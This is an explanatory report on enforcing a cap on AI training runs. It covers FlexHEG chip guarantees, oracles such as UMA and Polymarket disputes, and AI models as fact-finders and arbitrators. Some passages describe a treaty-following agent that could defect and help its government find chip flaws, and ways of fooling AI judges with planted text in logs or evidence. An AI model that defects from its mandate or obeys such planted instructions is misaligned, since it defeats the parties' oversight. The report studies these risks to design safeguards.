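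States that could not work together might duplicate the equipment. Every device would contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and would lock if their outputs did not match. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. Duplication would keep either bloc from secretly allowing a forbidden run, but either could still stop a permitted run by making its own processor produce a mismatched output. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, duplication raises the added cost from 5 percent to 10 percent.

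Aarne and Petrie see a similar risk in letting each bloc build the guarantee processors for the other's chips. A bloc could plant a flaw in the mechanism that licenses the chips to operate and later use that flaw to restrict its rival. They think such an exchange is more promising for the enclosures, since each bloc would want to build one that the other could not break.

Reliable devices would not be enough if a state could obtain chips without them. Aarne and Petrie call for oversight of production and a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden facilities and altered devices. Some chips would still escape oversight, but Aarne and Petrie argue that small numbers probably would not undermine control of the most powerful models. This is plausible as long as such models need very large numbers of chips. If training became much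 more efficient, the parties would have to lower the threshold for oversight.

FlexHEG was still a proposal in 2025. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the three reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (2025) sets out technical options, from new hardware built into the chip to retrofits and software changes. Petrie and Aarne expect the first versions to be improvised for particular chips, and perhaps not trustworthy enough for international use. Existing security modules offer a starting point, but their makers designed most of them against commercial threats, often under pressure to release new chips quickly. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan may provide better components. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) cites a US military research project from 2013 to 2017 as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible. That is encouraging for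 the software, but it does not show that an enclosure could withstand a government with years to study it.

### Where to put the block

The three designs require trust in different things and differ in the terms that they can enforce:

| | Proof-carrying contract | Treaty-following agent | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties must trust | The Airlock, the tools' records and the agent's isolation | The agent's training and judgment, and that each state really uses such agents | The design and manufacture of the devices, and the search for other chips |
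| Terms it can enforce | Precise conditions, plus the verdicts of an agreed expert | Almost anything that a treaty can express | Limits on what the devices can measure |
| What happens if a rule is wrong | The Airlock enforces it until the contract ends | The agent may follow the rule's purpose or exploit its wording | The devices enforce it until the required parties approve an update |

The designs that are easiest to verify have the most trouble with vague terms. A guarantee processor can count operations, but it cannot tell capabilities research from safety research, a distinction that Dean and Larsen's proposal would require. A treaty-following agent could read the engineers' plans and judge which kind of research they describe, but it might find a convenient reason to call the work safety research. A proof-carrying contract could leave the question to an expert, but the proof would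 then depend on the expert being right.

Developers could combine the designs. Suppose chips and treaty-following agents each let through one forbidden run in ten. If their failures were independent, one run in a hundred would get past both. But an agent that had stopped following the treaty might also help its government find flaws in the chips, which would make the two failures more likely to happen together.

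Blocking works best for promises not to do something. It can stop a state from exceeding a limit but cannot make it admit inspectors or share the profits from AI. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that a treaty could compel AI agents to perform such duties, but that works only if the agents control what the state has promised to provide. Otherwise, the parties still need money in escrow or a penalty for failing to act.

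### When a breach would be justified

The main legal objection to prevention is that some breaches are justified. Contract law often lets a party break a contract and pay compensation, which can be better for everyone when circumstances have changed. International law allows a state to answer another's violation with countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that countermeasures can include suspending treaty obligations. A system that made every breach impossible would remove these options.

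Suppose A discovers a dangerous flaw in its models. Fixing it is worth 50 to A but requires a training run above the cap. With a stake of 20 and an 80 percent chance of losing it, A's expected loss is 16, so it would go ahead. A reliable block would stop this run along with the selfish run worth 200. The stake would not deter a selfish run worth 50 either, since the expected loss is the same whatever A's reason. Prevention therefore makes most sense where a breach would do irreversible harm and would rarely be justified. A penalty is better where justified breaches are likely and money can repair the damage.

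The parties could write exceptions into the terms. A proof-carrying contract could allow a larger run once an agreed expert had confirmed an emergency. A treaty-following agent might recognize a lawful countermeasure and agree to carry it out, although a henchman would also claim that an unlawful countermeasure was lawful. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open when such a treaty should let states withdraw or suspend their obligations. With flexHEG, an exception might need the approval of a rival that benefits from refusing it.

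Prevention can also weaken the threat that sustains the cap in the repeated game, which is that each side will stop cooperating if the other does. If A got around its own block while B's chips kept enforcing the cap, A would get 32 every year and B only 2. B's block would therefore have to lift once A had broken the cap. But B's chips cannot observe A's data centers, so they would have to rely on reports, and anyone able to send them a false report of a breach could free B from the cap.

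## How an automatic system learns that a breach has occurred

A smart contract can guarantee that A loses its stake of 20 once the contract receives a report of a breach, but not that the report is true. Programmers call the source of such a report an oracle, and they call the difficulty of making an oracle trustworthy the oracle problem.

A contract on a blockchain cannot look up outside facts itself. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, explains that every computer in the network has to be able to repeat each calculation and get the same result. If each computer looked up a fact on the internet, the answers might differ. Somebody therefore has to look it up once and enter the answer in the shared record. The computers then all hold the same answer, but that is no evidence that it is correct. A contract running on an ordinary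 server could consult the internet directly, but it would still depend on whoever supplied the information.

### Kinds of oracle

The parties to the cap on training runs could choose among several kinds of oracle:

| Oracle | How it could find a breach of the cap | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or data feed | Meters on the chips report the computing power of each run | A meter breaks, or A tampers with it |
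| Named committee | Auditors whom both developers accept inspect the data centers | A bribes or threatens the auditors |
| Token vote | Holders of a digital token vote on whether A broke the cap | Someone acquires enough tokens to decide the vote |
| Optimistic oracle | A declares that it kept the cap, and the declaration stands unless someone disputes it within a week | Nobody outside A knows enough to dispute it |
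| AI model | A model reads the computing logs and the engineers' messages | The model misreads the evidence, or A plants text to mislead it |

Data feeds work best for facts that already exist as numbers, such as prices and sports scores. Chainlink, the dominant provider, has many operators fetch the same number and combines their answers, so that one faulty or dishonest operator has little effect. Combining answers does not help if someone has manipulated the number at its source. Kota cites 41 attacks on oracles in 2022 that cost blockchain-based financial services more than $400 million. Lehmann notes that with physical sensors, an equipment failure alone could trigger a payment between states.

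The other kinds of oracle are easiest to observe in prediction markets, where people bet on events and the operator must establish what happened before paying the winners. (Reinsberg suggested that treaties could take their facts from the prices in such markets, but these markets need an oracle themselves.) Kalshi, a regulated American market, has its own staff check each outcome against sources the company named in advance, and a review committee handles unclear cases. Customers know who is responsible, but they have to trust one company, and its staff must look at every bet.

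Kalshi's competitor Polymarket mostly leaves this work to outsiders through an optimistic oracle called UMA:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and deposits a bond, typically $750.
2. If nobody objects within a set period, between two hours and two days, the proposal becomes final.
3. Anyone who objects must deposit an equal bond. A first dispute can cancel the proposal and restart the process, and a later one can send the question to a vote.
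4. Holders of the UMA token submit sealed votes and then reveal them. An outcome needs 65 percent to pass, and those who voted against it lose some of their tokens.

Most questions never reach the vote. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, about 1 percent. The disputes that do reach a vote are often routine. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54 percent ended in a ruling that the proposal came too early.

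This record is only limited evidence that an optimistic oracle could enforce the training cap, because Polymarket's questions mostly concern public events that anyone with an internet connection can check. A's training runs take place inside its own data centers, so B might suspect that a run was too large but have nothing to show the voters. The oracle would then treat B's silence as proof that A had complied. It could enforce the cap only if measurements or logs first reached people who had a reason to check them.

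### What it costs to corrupt an oracle

Let V be what an attacker would gain from a false report, h the chance that the attempt succeeds, and K its cost, including any expected punishment. Bribing the oracle or forging its evidence pays if

hV > K.

Suppose an auditor is about to report A for breaking the cap, and a bribe of 6 has an even chance of stopping the report. If A would otherwise lose a stake of 20, the bribe is worth 10 to A on average and costs only 6, so A has reason to offer it. If the stake were 10, the bribe would be worth only 5 and A would not offer it, so this auditor is safe only for the smaller contract.

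The prospect of bribery also weakens the deterrent before anyone has broken the cap. Whenever the auditor is about to find against A, rightly or wrongly, A can expect to lose 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 16 instead of 20. Deterring A takes an expected loss of 17.1, so A would break the cap and plan to pay the auditor if caught. Raising the stake to 23 would restore the deterrent in this case. But if the bribe always worked, A would never lose more than 6, and no stake would be large enough.

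V can also exceed the stake, because people outside the contract may profit from a false report. An investor who had bet against A's shares, for example, might pay for a finding that A had cheated. In a prediction market, almost anyone can acquire such an interest. Liu and colleagues describe how an attacker could wait until the result is clear, buy up bets on the losing side for almost nothing, and then corrupt the oracle so that those bets pay out.

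The cost of attacking a token vote depends on how many tokens the attacker has to put at risk. Suppose all the tokens behind a vote are worth W, and 65 percent of them decide it. For the vote to be secure, Liu and colleagues require 0.65W to be at least as large as the possible gain. Protecting a contract with 20 at stake therefore requires a W of at least about 30.8. The same tokens could not safely protect two such contracts at once, because an attacker who corrupted both votes would gain 40 and risk only 20.

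Even this assumes that the attacker would lose its tokens afterwards. UMA treats the winning vote as the correct one, so a corrupt majority keeps its tokens and loses money only if the scandal lowers their price. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, points out that a lower price would also make the next attack cheaper. Liu and colleagues compared the money at stake in 3,029 disputed Polymarket bets with the value of the tokens that UMA's voters had staked at the time. In 24 cases, less than 1 percent of the total, the possible gain was larger than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote, and an attacker would look for such cases.

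Liu and colleagues would let anyone appeal to a higher authority after the vote. The result would stand, but the authority could confiscate the tokens of those who voted for a false outcome and use them to compensate the people who lost money. Voters would also receive a reward for checking the evidence. In a simulation based on past disputes, a reward of about $480 was enough for 99 percent of the bets that the system could secure, even if each voter needed about 20 minutes to check the facts. The weak point is the higher authority, which Liu and colleagues assume always recognizes a false outcome. They also assume that somebody always appeals against one. If an attacker could bribe the authority for less than the price of the tokens, the larger vote would add little security.

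### The minerals deal and the missile report

In March 2025, Polymarket's customers were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, in a market with a trading volume of about $7 million. Although the two countries had not reached an agreement, someone proposed "yes" as the outcome, and UMA's voters confirmed that answer after someone else disputed it. According to CoinDesk (2025), the market's implied probability of a deal rose from 9 to 100 percent between March 24 and 25. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that a single holder cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, about 25 percent of the votes.

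If the allegation is correct, this holder was still far short of 65 percent, so many others must also have voted "yes". They could have done so without colluding, because UMA penalizes voters on the losing side, which makes it safest to vote as the others will. The truth is usually easiest for strangers to agree on, but a large holder visibly backing another answer can become a better guide to the result. *SoK* gives the minerals bet as an example. Sealed votes make a large holder harder to follow, but the holder can still announce its position. A few holders could also decide a vote by themselves. When *SoK* appeared, the five largest accounts controlled 45.6 percent of the votes and the 13 largest more than 65 percent.

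Nechepurenko describes a newer version of UMA's oracle that can restrict who may propose an outcome. This should reduce premature proposals, which cause most of the disputes. It would have been only a partial remedy in the minerals case, where somebody proposed "yes" too early but the token holders then made the mistake final.

An attacker can also target the evidence voters rely on instead of the voters themselves. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for the Times of Israel, wrote that an Iranian missile had struck near Beit Shemesh. Polymarket's customers had traded about $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. According to Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report*, people who had apparently bet on "no" urged Fabian to write that the object was a fragment of an Israeli interceptor. One of them threatened to kill him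 over an expected loss of $900,000 and listed details about his family and home. Another bettor offered one of Fabian's colleagues a share of the winnings for getting the story changed. Fabian refused to change it and went to the police. ReadWrite's *Death threats over Polymarket bet spark scrutiny* reported that Polymarket condemned the threats and banned the accounts involved.

Fabian had no part in the bet, and UMA's bonds and penalties neither protected him nor gave him a reason to be accurate. Threatening a reporter costs much less than buying 65 percent of the votes. The threats might have failed even if he had given in, because there was also military reporting and video of the strike. For the training cap, the equivalent targets would be the technician who installs the meters or the engineer who labels jobs in the computing log. Making the final decision expensive to corrupt offers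 little protection if every decision depends on one such person.

### AI models as finders of fact

An AI model can read far more evidence than a committee or a crowd of voters, at very little cost. UMA's AI tool answers a question for about half a cent, according to Kota, and can reply "too early" when there is not enough evidence.

Kota tested models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta on 1,189 Kalshi questions about events that had already happened. A search engine supplied up to ten sources for each question, and every model saw the same ones. Kota then compared the models' answers with Kalshi's official results:

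| Method | Share of questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 100% | 82.4% |
| Vote weighted by each model's confidence | 100% | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read one another's arguments | 100% | 76.1% |
| All three agree and are highly confident | 47% | 97.9% |
| The models split two to one | 18% | 57.8% |

Three models that were each right 82 percent of the time would reach about 91 percent by majority vote if their mistakes were independent, but when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77 percent of the time. The debates changed only 88 of 3,567 answers and produced a net loss of two correct ones. Kota attributes the debates' poor result to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but with so few answers changed, this can explain only a small part of it.

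If a model judged the training cap with 83.4 percent accuracy and was equally likely to err in either direction, the smallest sufficient stake would be about 18, and false findings would cost an honest developer about 3 a year on average. At 97.9 percent accuracy, the stake could fall to about 12.5 and the average cost to 0.3. This supports Kota's proposal to let the models settle the cases in which they confidently agree and send the rest to people. In the test, however, people would still have had to settle more than half of the questions.

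Kota's models are well behind today's best, so newer ones would probably do better. But accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. The weighted vote was right on 93 percent of sports questions but only 58 percent of the 50 questions about companies, which are closer to what an oracle for the training cap would have to answer.

Some of the mistakes would be particularly dangerous in enforcement. For example, all three models answered "no" when asked whether the S&P 500 share index had risen above 6,699.99 during a certain period. It had, but the search returned only old forecasts, and the models treated missing evidence as evidence that nothing had happened. A model that relied on A's own logs could make the same mistake if A left out the oversized run.

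In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) had five models search the web and decide 259 disputed Polymarket bets. The models agreed with UMA's final result in 71 to 90 percent of cases. That is a high rate for contested questions, but it does not measure accuracy, since a model that repeated UMA's mistake about the minerals deal would have counted as a success. Wen and colleagues also relied on instructions to keep the models from using information published after UMA's decision, so some answers may have come from reports of the result.

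Both tests used ordinary web pages, so they reveal little about how models would handle text written to mislead them. Fixing the expert model and its prompt in advance, as Ciliberto and colleagues propose, stops either side from switching to a more favorable model later, but it also lets a cheater practice. A could run a private copy of the model and try thousands of misleading log entries until one reliably produced a verdict of "no breach". The cost K would then be small and the chance of success h close to one, so forgery would be profitable even for a modest stake. Keeping the choice of model secret would make practice harder, but B could not then check that the model was fair. Adding more models might not help much if text that fools one tends to fool the others.

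### When everyone agrees on the facts

In the summer of 2025, Polymarket's customers bet on whether President Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Some bettors called this a suit, but others objected that the pieces did not match or that he wore no tie. 404 Media reported that more than $160 million was at stake a few hours before the final ruling, and Wen and colleagues reported a total trading volume of over $200 million. The first result, on July 1, was "yes". After a dispute, UMA's voters changed it to "no". They had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

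The dispute was about what "suit" meant in the terms of the bet. Photographs already showed what Zelensky was wearing, so a better camera would not have helped. Some of the losers accused large token holders of manipulating the vote, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to prove either side right, because a voter protecting a bet could give the same reasons as one who honestly thought the outfit was not a suit. Vague terms therefore make an oracle easier to corrupt, because the attacker is less likely to be exposed. Liu and colleagues' remedy of confiscating dishonest voters' tokens does not work in such cases, because it requires a correct answer to compare the votes with, so they exclude ambiguous bets from their guarantee.

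A 2026 dispute concerned a Polymarket bet on whether the company Strategy would sell Bitcoin by a deadline. Strategy sold some in May, before the deadline, but disclosed the sale only after it. The ruling was "no", and some of the bettors sued Polymarket. A perfect record of Strategy's transactions would have shown when it sold the Bitcoin, but not whether the bet's terms also required the sale to be announced by the deadline.

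It is hard to say how common such disputes are. Only 2 percent of the UMA votes that Liu and colleagues examined ended in "unknown", but this figure leaves out cases like the suit, in which voters gave a definite answer to an ambiguous question. Wen and colleagues tested whether four models could predict disputes from wording alone, using the rules of 1,098 bets, half of which people later disputed. The best model classified 57 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports, and that unclear wording is not decisive. But wording can seem clear until an event tests it, as "suit" probably did to most people before they saw Zelensky's jacket.

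Polymarket deals with some of these problems by clarifying the rules of a bet after it has opened. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications with a known time of publication. Most came after the request for an answer was made but before anyone had proposed one. A clarification at that stage can prevent a dispute, but it can also decide who wins, so whoever writes it has some of the power meant for the oracle. The developers would face the same difficulty if A trained a model in two stages. Even if meters perfectly measured the computing power used in each stage, A and B might disagree about whether the cap applied to each stage or to the total.

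## AI systems as judges of disputes

Once the facts are known, an adjudicator still has to apply the terms to them. For example, the cap might be 100 units of computing power per training run, and A might train in two stages that use 60 units each. The adjudicator then has to decide whether A made one run of 120 units, which would break the cap, or two runs of 60, which would not.

An adjudicator has more discretion when a term is a standard than when it is a rule. A rule, such as "at most 100 units per run", ties the consequence to something people can check without forming an opinion. A standard, such as "each developer will take reasonable care to secure its models", leaves the adjudicator to decide what the term requires in each case. A developer knows in advance what a rule allows, but it can also plan around the rule by stopping one run at 99 units and starting another. Even a rule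 therefore needs some interpretation, because the adjudicator must decide whether the two stages count as one run. A standard against evading the cap would cover this trick and others nobody has thought of yet, but neither developer could be sure what it forbade until the adjudicator had ruled.

American judges have begun asking AI models for help with such questions. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* mentions a federal appellate judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, although the court decided the case on another issue.

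Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that computation cannot replace judgment in three kinds of cases (Legal Theory Blog, *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026). In the first, social or technological change produces facts that the law did not anticipate. In the second, everyone agrees on the facts, but the legal standard does not settle how to classify them. In the third, the adjudicator must weigh considerations that have no common measure. All three require a choice between human values that people dispute and keep revising. This is a good objection to a program that only applies fixed rules, but a weaker one to a language model, which has learned from a vast number of human arguments about those values. Even if a model could imitate such a choice well, it would still need to be given the authority to make it.

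### The AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution, has offered an AI Arbitrator since November 2025. Its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limits the system to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) adds that the cases must be low in value and raise no complex factual or legal issues, and that the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

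The parties first submit their claims, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarizes these, and the parties correct the summaries. A human arbitrator then reviews the summaries and the parties' comments. The system analyzes the main issues, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award. The arbitrator revises the draft where necessary and issues the final award. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties see neither the analysis of the issues nor the draft.

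Despite its name, the system is closer to a law clerk than to a judge. How much the human arbitrators decide depends on how often they make substantive changes to the drafts, and the parties cannot tell this from the awards they receive.

The Association claims that the tool resolves cases 20 to 25 percent faster and 35 to 45 percent more cheaply. These figures cannot come from finished cases, because they were already circulating in February 2026 and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced its first award as of March. Akin attributes the savings to trials and also repeats a projection that a case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That reduction of 40 to 50 percent is about twice the 20 to 25 percent that the Association claims.

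The American Arbitration Association has extended the technology faster than parties have adopted it. In March 2026, it announced the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction of how an arbitrator might decide a commercial or construction dispute (American Arbitration Association, 2026). In *Arbitration* (2026), Dechert expected the AI Arbitrator to cover more types of disputes later that year.

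Quinn Emanuel partly blames the slow start on the need for both sides to consent. Once a dispute has begun, a party that expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster decision. A and B should therefore choose their adjudicator when they sign the cap, before either knows which of them will be accused.

### How AI judges compare with human ones

The best evidence on how AI models would rule comes from repeating experiments that researchers first ran on human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave judges an appeal in a war-crimes case. They varied the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics and whether a weak precedent, an earlier decision on a similar question, supported the lower court. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's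 characteristics. The rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of the 31 US federal judges in the original experiment. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant was. This was the opposite of how the judges had decided, but similar to how law students had. Posner and Saran reworded the instructions in several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked. They called it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rules and sets other considerations aside.

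They then tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary problem in *Silicon Formalism*. The human results came from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, both people involved lived in the other state, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied. Half of the versions placed the judge in Wyoming, where a rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. The other half used South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The researchers took this to be the shared home state. They also varied which party seemed more sympathetic.

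Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the paper, gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

There were only two possible answers, so a judge who tossed a coin would have scored about 50 percent. In the training cap example, suppose the facts were certain but the adjudicator followed the terms only 52 percent of the time, whether or not A had broken the cap. A would lose its stake in 52 percent of cases after breaking the cap and in 48 percent after keeping it. The smallest stake that deterred a gain of 12 would be 300, and a developer that kept the cap would lose 144 on average. With an adjudicator that made no mistakes, a stake of 12 would be enough.

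The comparison is weaker evidence against human judges than it looks. Each of the eight versions of the case went to only about eight judges. As the French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains, the rule also always pointed to the place of the accident and the standard always to the shared home state, so judges who simply preferred one of those answers would seem to be reacting to the difference between rules and standards. GPT-5 may also have had an unfair advantage, because Klerman and Spamann published their study three years before OpenAI released the model.

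Models have been less reliable at identifying when a text has more than one reasonable meaning. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, whether the disputed text in eight federal appeals cases was ambiguous. Its answer differed from the court's in four. Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate, but this kind of mistake matters for automatic enforcement because a model that misses the ambiguity in "training run" will not refer the two-stage run to a person.

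Newer models score somewhat higher on tests of legal reasoning. On LegalBench, a collection of such tasks, GPT-5 led at its release with 84.6 percent, according to Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5*. By October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88.56 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 86.97 percent, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench*. Unlike many disputes that reach a judge, these tasks have answers that can be marked right or wrong.

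### When a judge should depart from the rules

Posner himself doubts that perfect obedience to the law makes a good judge. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he pointed out in an April 2026 lecture that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran suggest that experienced judges depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. Where the law sets a standard, some of the 48 percent of decisions that the experiment counted as departures may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

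The two experiments offer little support for the explanation that the judges were correcting injustices. In the war-crimes case, the judges were influenced by characteristics that should not have mattered, and they did not mention them in their reasons. In the accident case, sympathy had no measurable effect, and the law had at most a weak one.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides better evidence. It reports about 50,000 decisions from six experiments designed to set a legal rule against the fair outcome, and compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced law and fairness, while the models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy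 for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. In contract experiments described in Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes gave up a right or shared a loss when the other side was in real hardship, while GPT-4o almost never shared the loss.

Katz and Zamir tested older models, and current ones may behave differently. But if they behave the same way, the instruction to the AI judge matters as much as any clause in the contract. A judge told to "apply the cap as written" would make A forfeit its stake for a run that exceeded the cap, even if the run fixed a dangerous flaw in A's models. If told instead to "decide what is fair", the judge might give little weight to the number in the cap.

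Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. This consistency appeals to rivals because each can predict how the adjudicator will treat it, and neither has to fear a judge who privately favors the other. However, an AI judge that misreads a clause will misread it every time, whereas different human judges make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over many cases. A developer that discovers the AI's error can exploit it until someone changes the model or the clause.

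A formalist judge seems easier to justify for the cap itself than in an ordinary court. Citizens of one country can accept some discretion because they share a legal system and can criticize or replace its judges. A and B share much less, and each would suspect that any departure from the text was a favor to the other. They could have an AI system apply the cap as a strict rule and let a panel of people whom both accept handle a narrow exception for emergencies.

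### Whose model decides

Even a judge that treats both parties alike may bring its own view of what a promise means. For a working paper from the legal-software company Filevine, John Rizner and Matthew Krzus asked five AI systems for advice on a classic question in contract law, whether someone should break a contract for a better offer if they could fully compensate the other side for its loss. One school of thought treats a contract as a choice between performing and paying, so breaking it is acceptable. Another treats it as a moral commitment that money cannot simply replace.

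Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, an article for Vanderbilt Law School, reports 158,388 decisions by AI models on whether to break a contract to take another offer. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent of the time. Every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at an offer of about $2,001, so they did not disagree about the arithmetic.

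The experiment tested how models advise one party, not how they rule between two. A model that advises against breaking a contract might still rule correctly on what the contract requires. Rulings do differ between models, though, with scores ranging from 50 to 100 percent in the accident case. As models improve, they should increasingly agree on questions with a clear legal answer. There is less reason to expect agreement where models differ over values, since models that did the sums equally well gave nearly opposite advice. If the cap contained a standard such as "good faith", the choice of model would partly determine who won.

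The models' recommendations also depended on wording, in ways that would be hard to predict. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised the rate of recommending breach by 24.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 but lowered it by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A clause that fixed the damages in advance raised the rate by 8.9 points on average, as if it set a price for breaking the contract. A forfeitable deposit also looks like a price, so adding one to an agreement might make an AI adviser more likely to recommend breaking the cap.

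Rizner suggests that parties agree on a "model of record" when they sign, much as Ciliberto and colleagues would have them fix the expert model. Agreeing on a model is especially difficult for AI developers, because they make the most capable models themselves. Neither A nor B would accept a judge that the other had trained. A model from a third company might be weaker, and that company may compete with both. The developers could appoint one model from each side and let a person decide when the models disagree. This guards against open favoritism, but the two models might still make the same mistake, as the models that Kota tested often did.

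### Arguments aimed at the model

A party can try to influence an AI judge without improving its case. The party might place text in its evidence that the model treats as an instruction, or learn which phrases sway the model. Someone could also tamper with the material a model learns from, a danger that a speaker raised in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*. Akin warns that a cyberattack on an AI arbitration tool could make it bypass its safeguards or disclose confidential documents.

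Advocates have always adapted their arguments to the judge, and some adaptation is harmless. Dechert advises parties to make their submissions easy for the AI to read, with clear headings and a logical order, and to test their documents in the Resolution Simulator first. But the simulator uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator, so a party could rehearse its arguments on it, as A could on a private copy of an oracle's model. Rehearsing against a human judge is harder because nobody can copy one.

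In a dispute between two parties, unlike in a search of A's computing logs, B can read what A submits and has every reason to look for planted text. In the Association's procedure, the parties also check the AI's summaries, so they might notice a manipulated one. Manipulation that affected only the analysis of the issues or the draft award would be harder to catch, because only the human arbitrator sees those. Converting every submission to plain text, keeping a complete record and comparing the verdicts of several models would each make tampering harder, but none would prove that a verdict was free of it.

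### Reasons and appeals

The losing party in a court usually receives reasons that help it decide whether to appeal. Like Maas and Olasunkanmi, Posner doubts that the reasons an AI system gives are what led to its decision, according to the University of Chicago Law School. The human judges Spamann and Klöhn studied had the same failing, because their written reasons omitted the characteristics that had made the largest difference. An AI judge can at least be easier to test. A and B could run the same case again with their names exchanged and see whether the names affected the verdict. With human judges, researchers have to give each version to different people and compare the averages.

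Such tests reveal only the influences that somebody thinks to check for. They also do not settle close cases, where either verdict would be reasonable. Posner said of such cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". People can criticize a human judge's choice, hold the judge to account for it and appoint someone different next time.

Asking the same model again is hardly an appeal, because it will probably repeat its mistake. Appeals to a higher court also settle the meaning of a term for later cases. If a panel ruled that a two-stage run counted as one run, the AI judge would have to apply that ruling from then on. The evidence on whether AI judges follow precedent is mixed. GPT-4o followed it closely in the war-crimes case, but Katz and Zamir found that supplying precedents had little effect on the models they tested. Perhaps the precedents added little because the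 models already had a clear rule to follow. A and B could avoid the uncertainty by writing each ruling into the terms of their agreement.

An appeal to a person works only if the person thinks independently. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that judges may rely on AI output uncritically, and argue that the way software presents the output affects whether they do. An arbitrator who starts with a polished draft may check it for errors without asking whether a different result would be better. As a safeguard, reviewers could reach a provisional decision in some cases before seeing the draft. If these decisions differed from the drafts much more often than reviewers normally changed drafts, the ordinary review would be too weak. Review also protects a party less if the program has already taken that party's money.

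### What the law allows

Scher argues that an American judge who consults a language model may be violating judicial ethics rules against private communications about a case, because the parties are not there to respond to the model's output. Arbitration reduces this problem by letting the parties agree to the model beforehand.

The European Union's AI Act permits AI in both settings but treats it as high-risk. As Akin explains, this category includes systems that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law and apply the law, as well as systems that do similar work in alternative dispute resolution. Their providers must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, transparency and security. Organizations that use them must keep logs, maintain human oversight and report serious incidents. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters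 Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act classifies by their use, including those for dispute resolution, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

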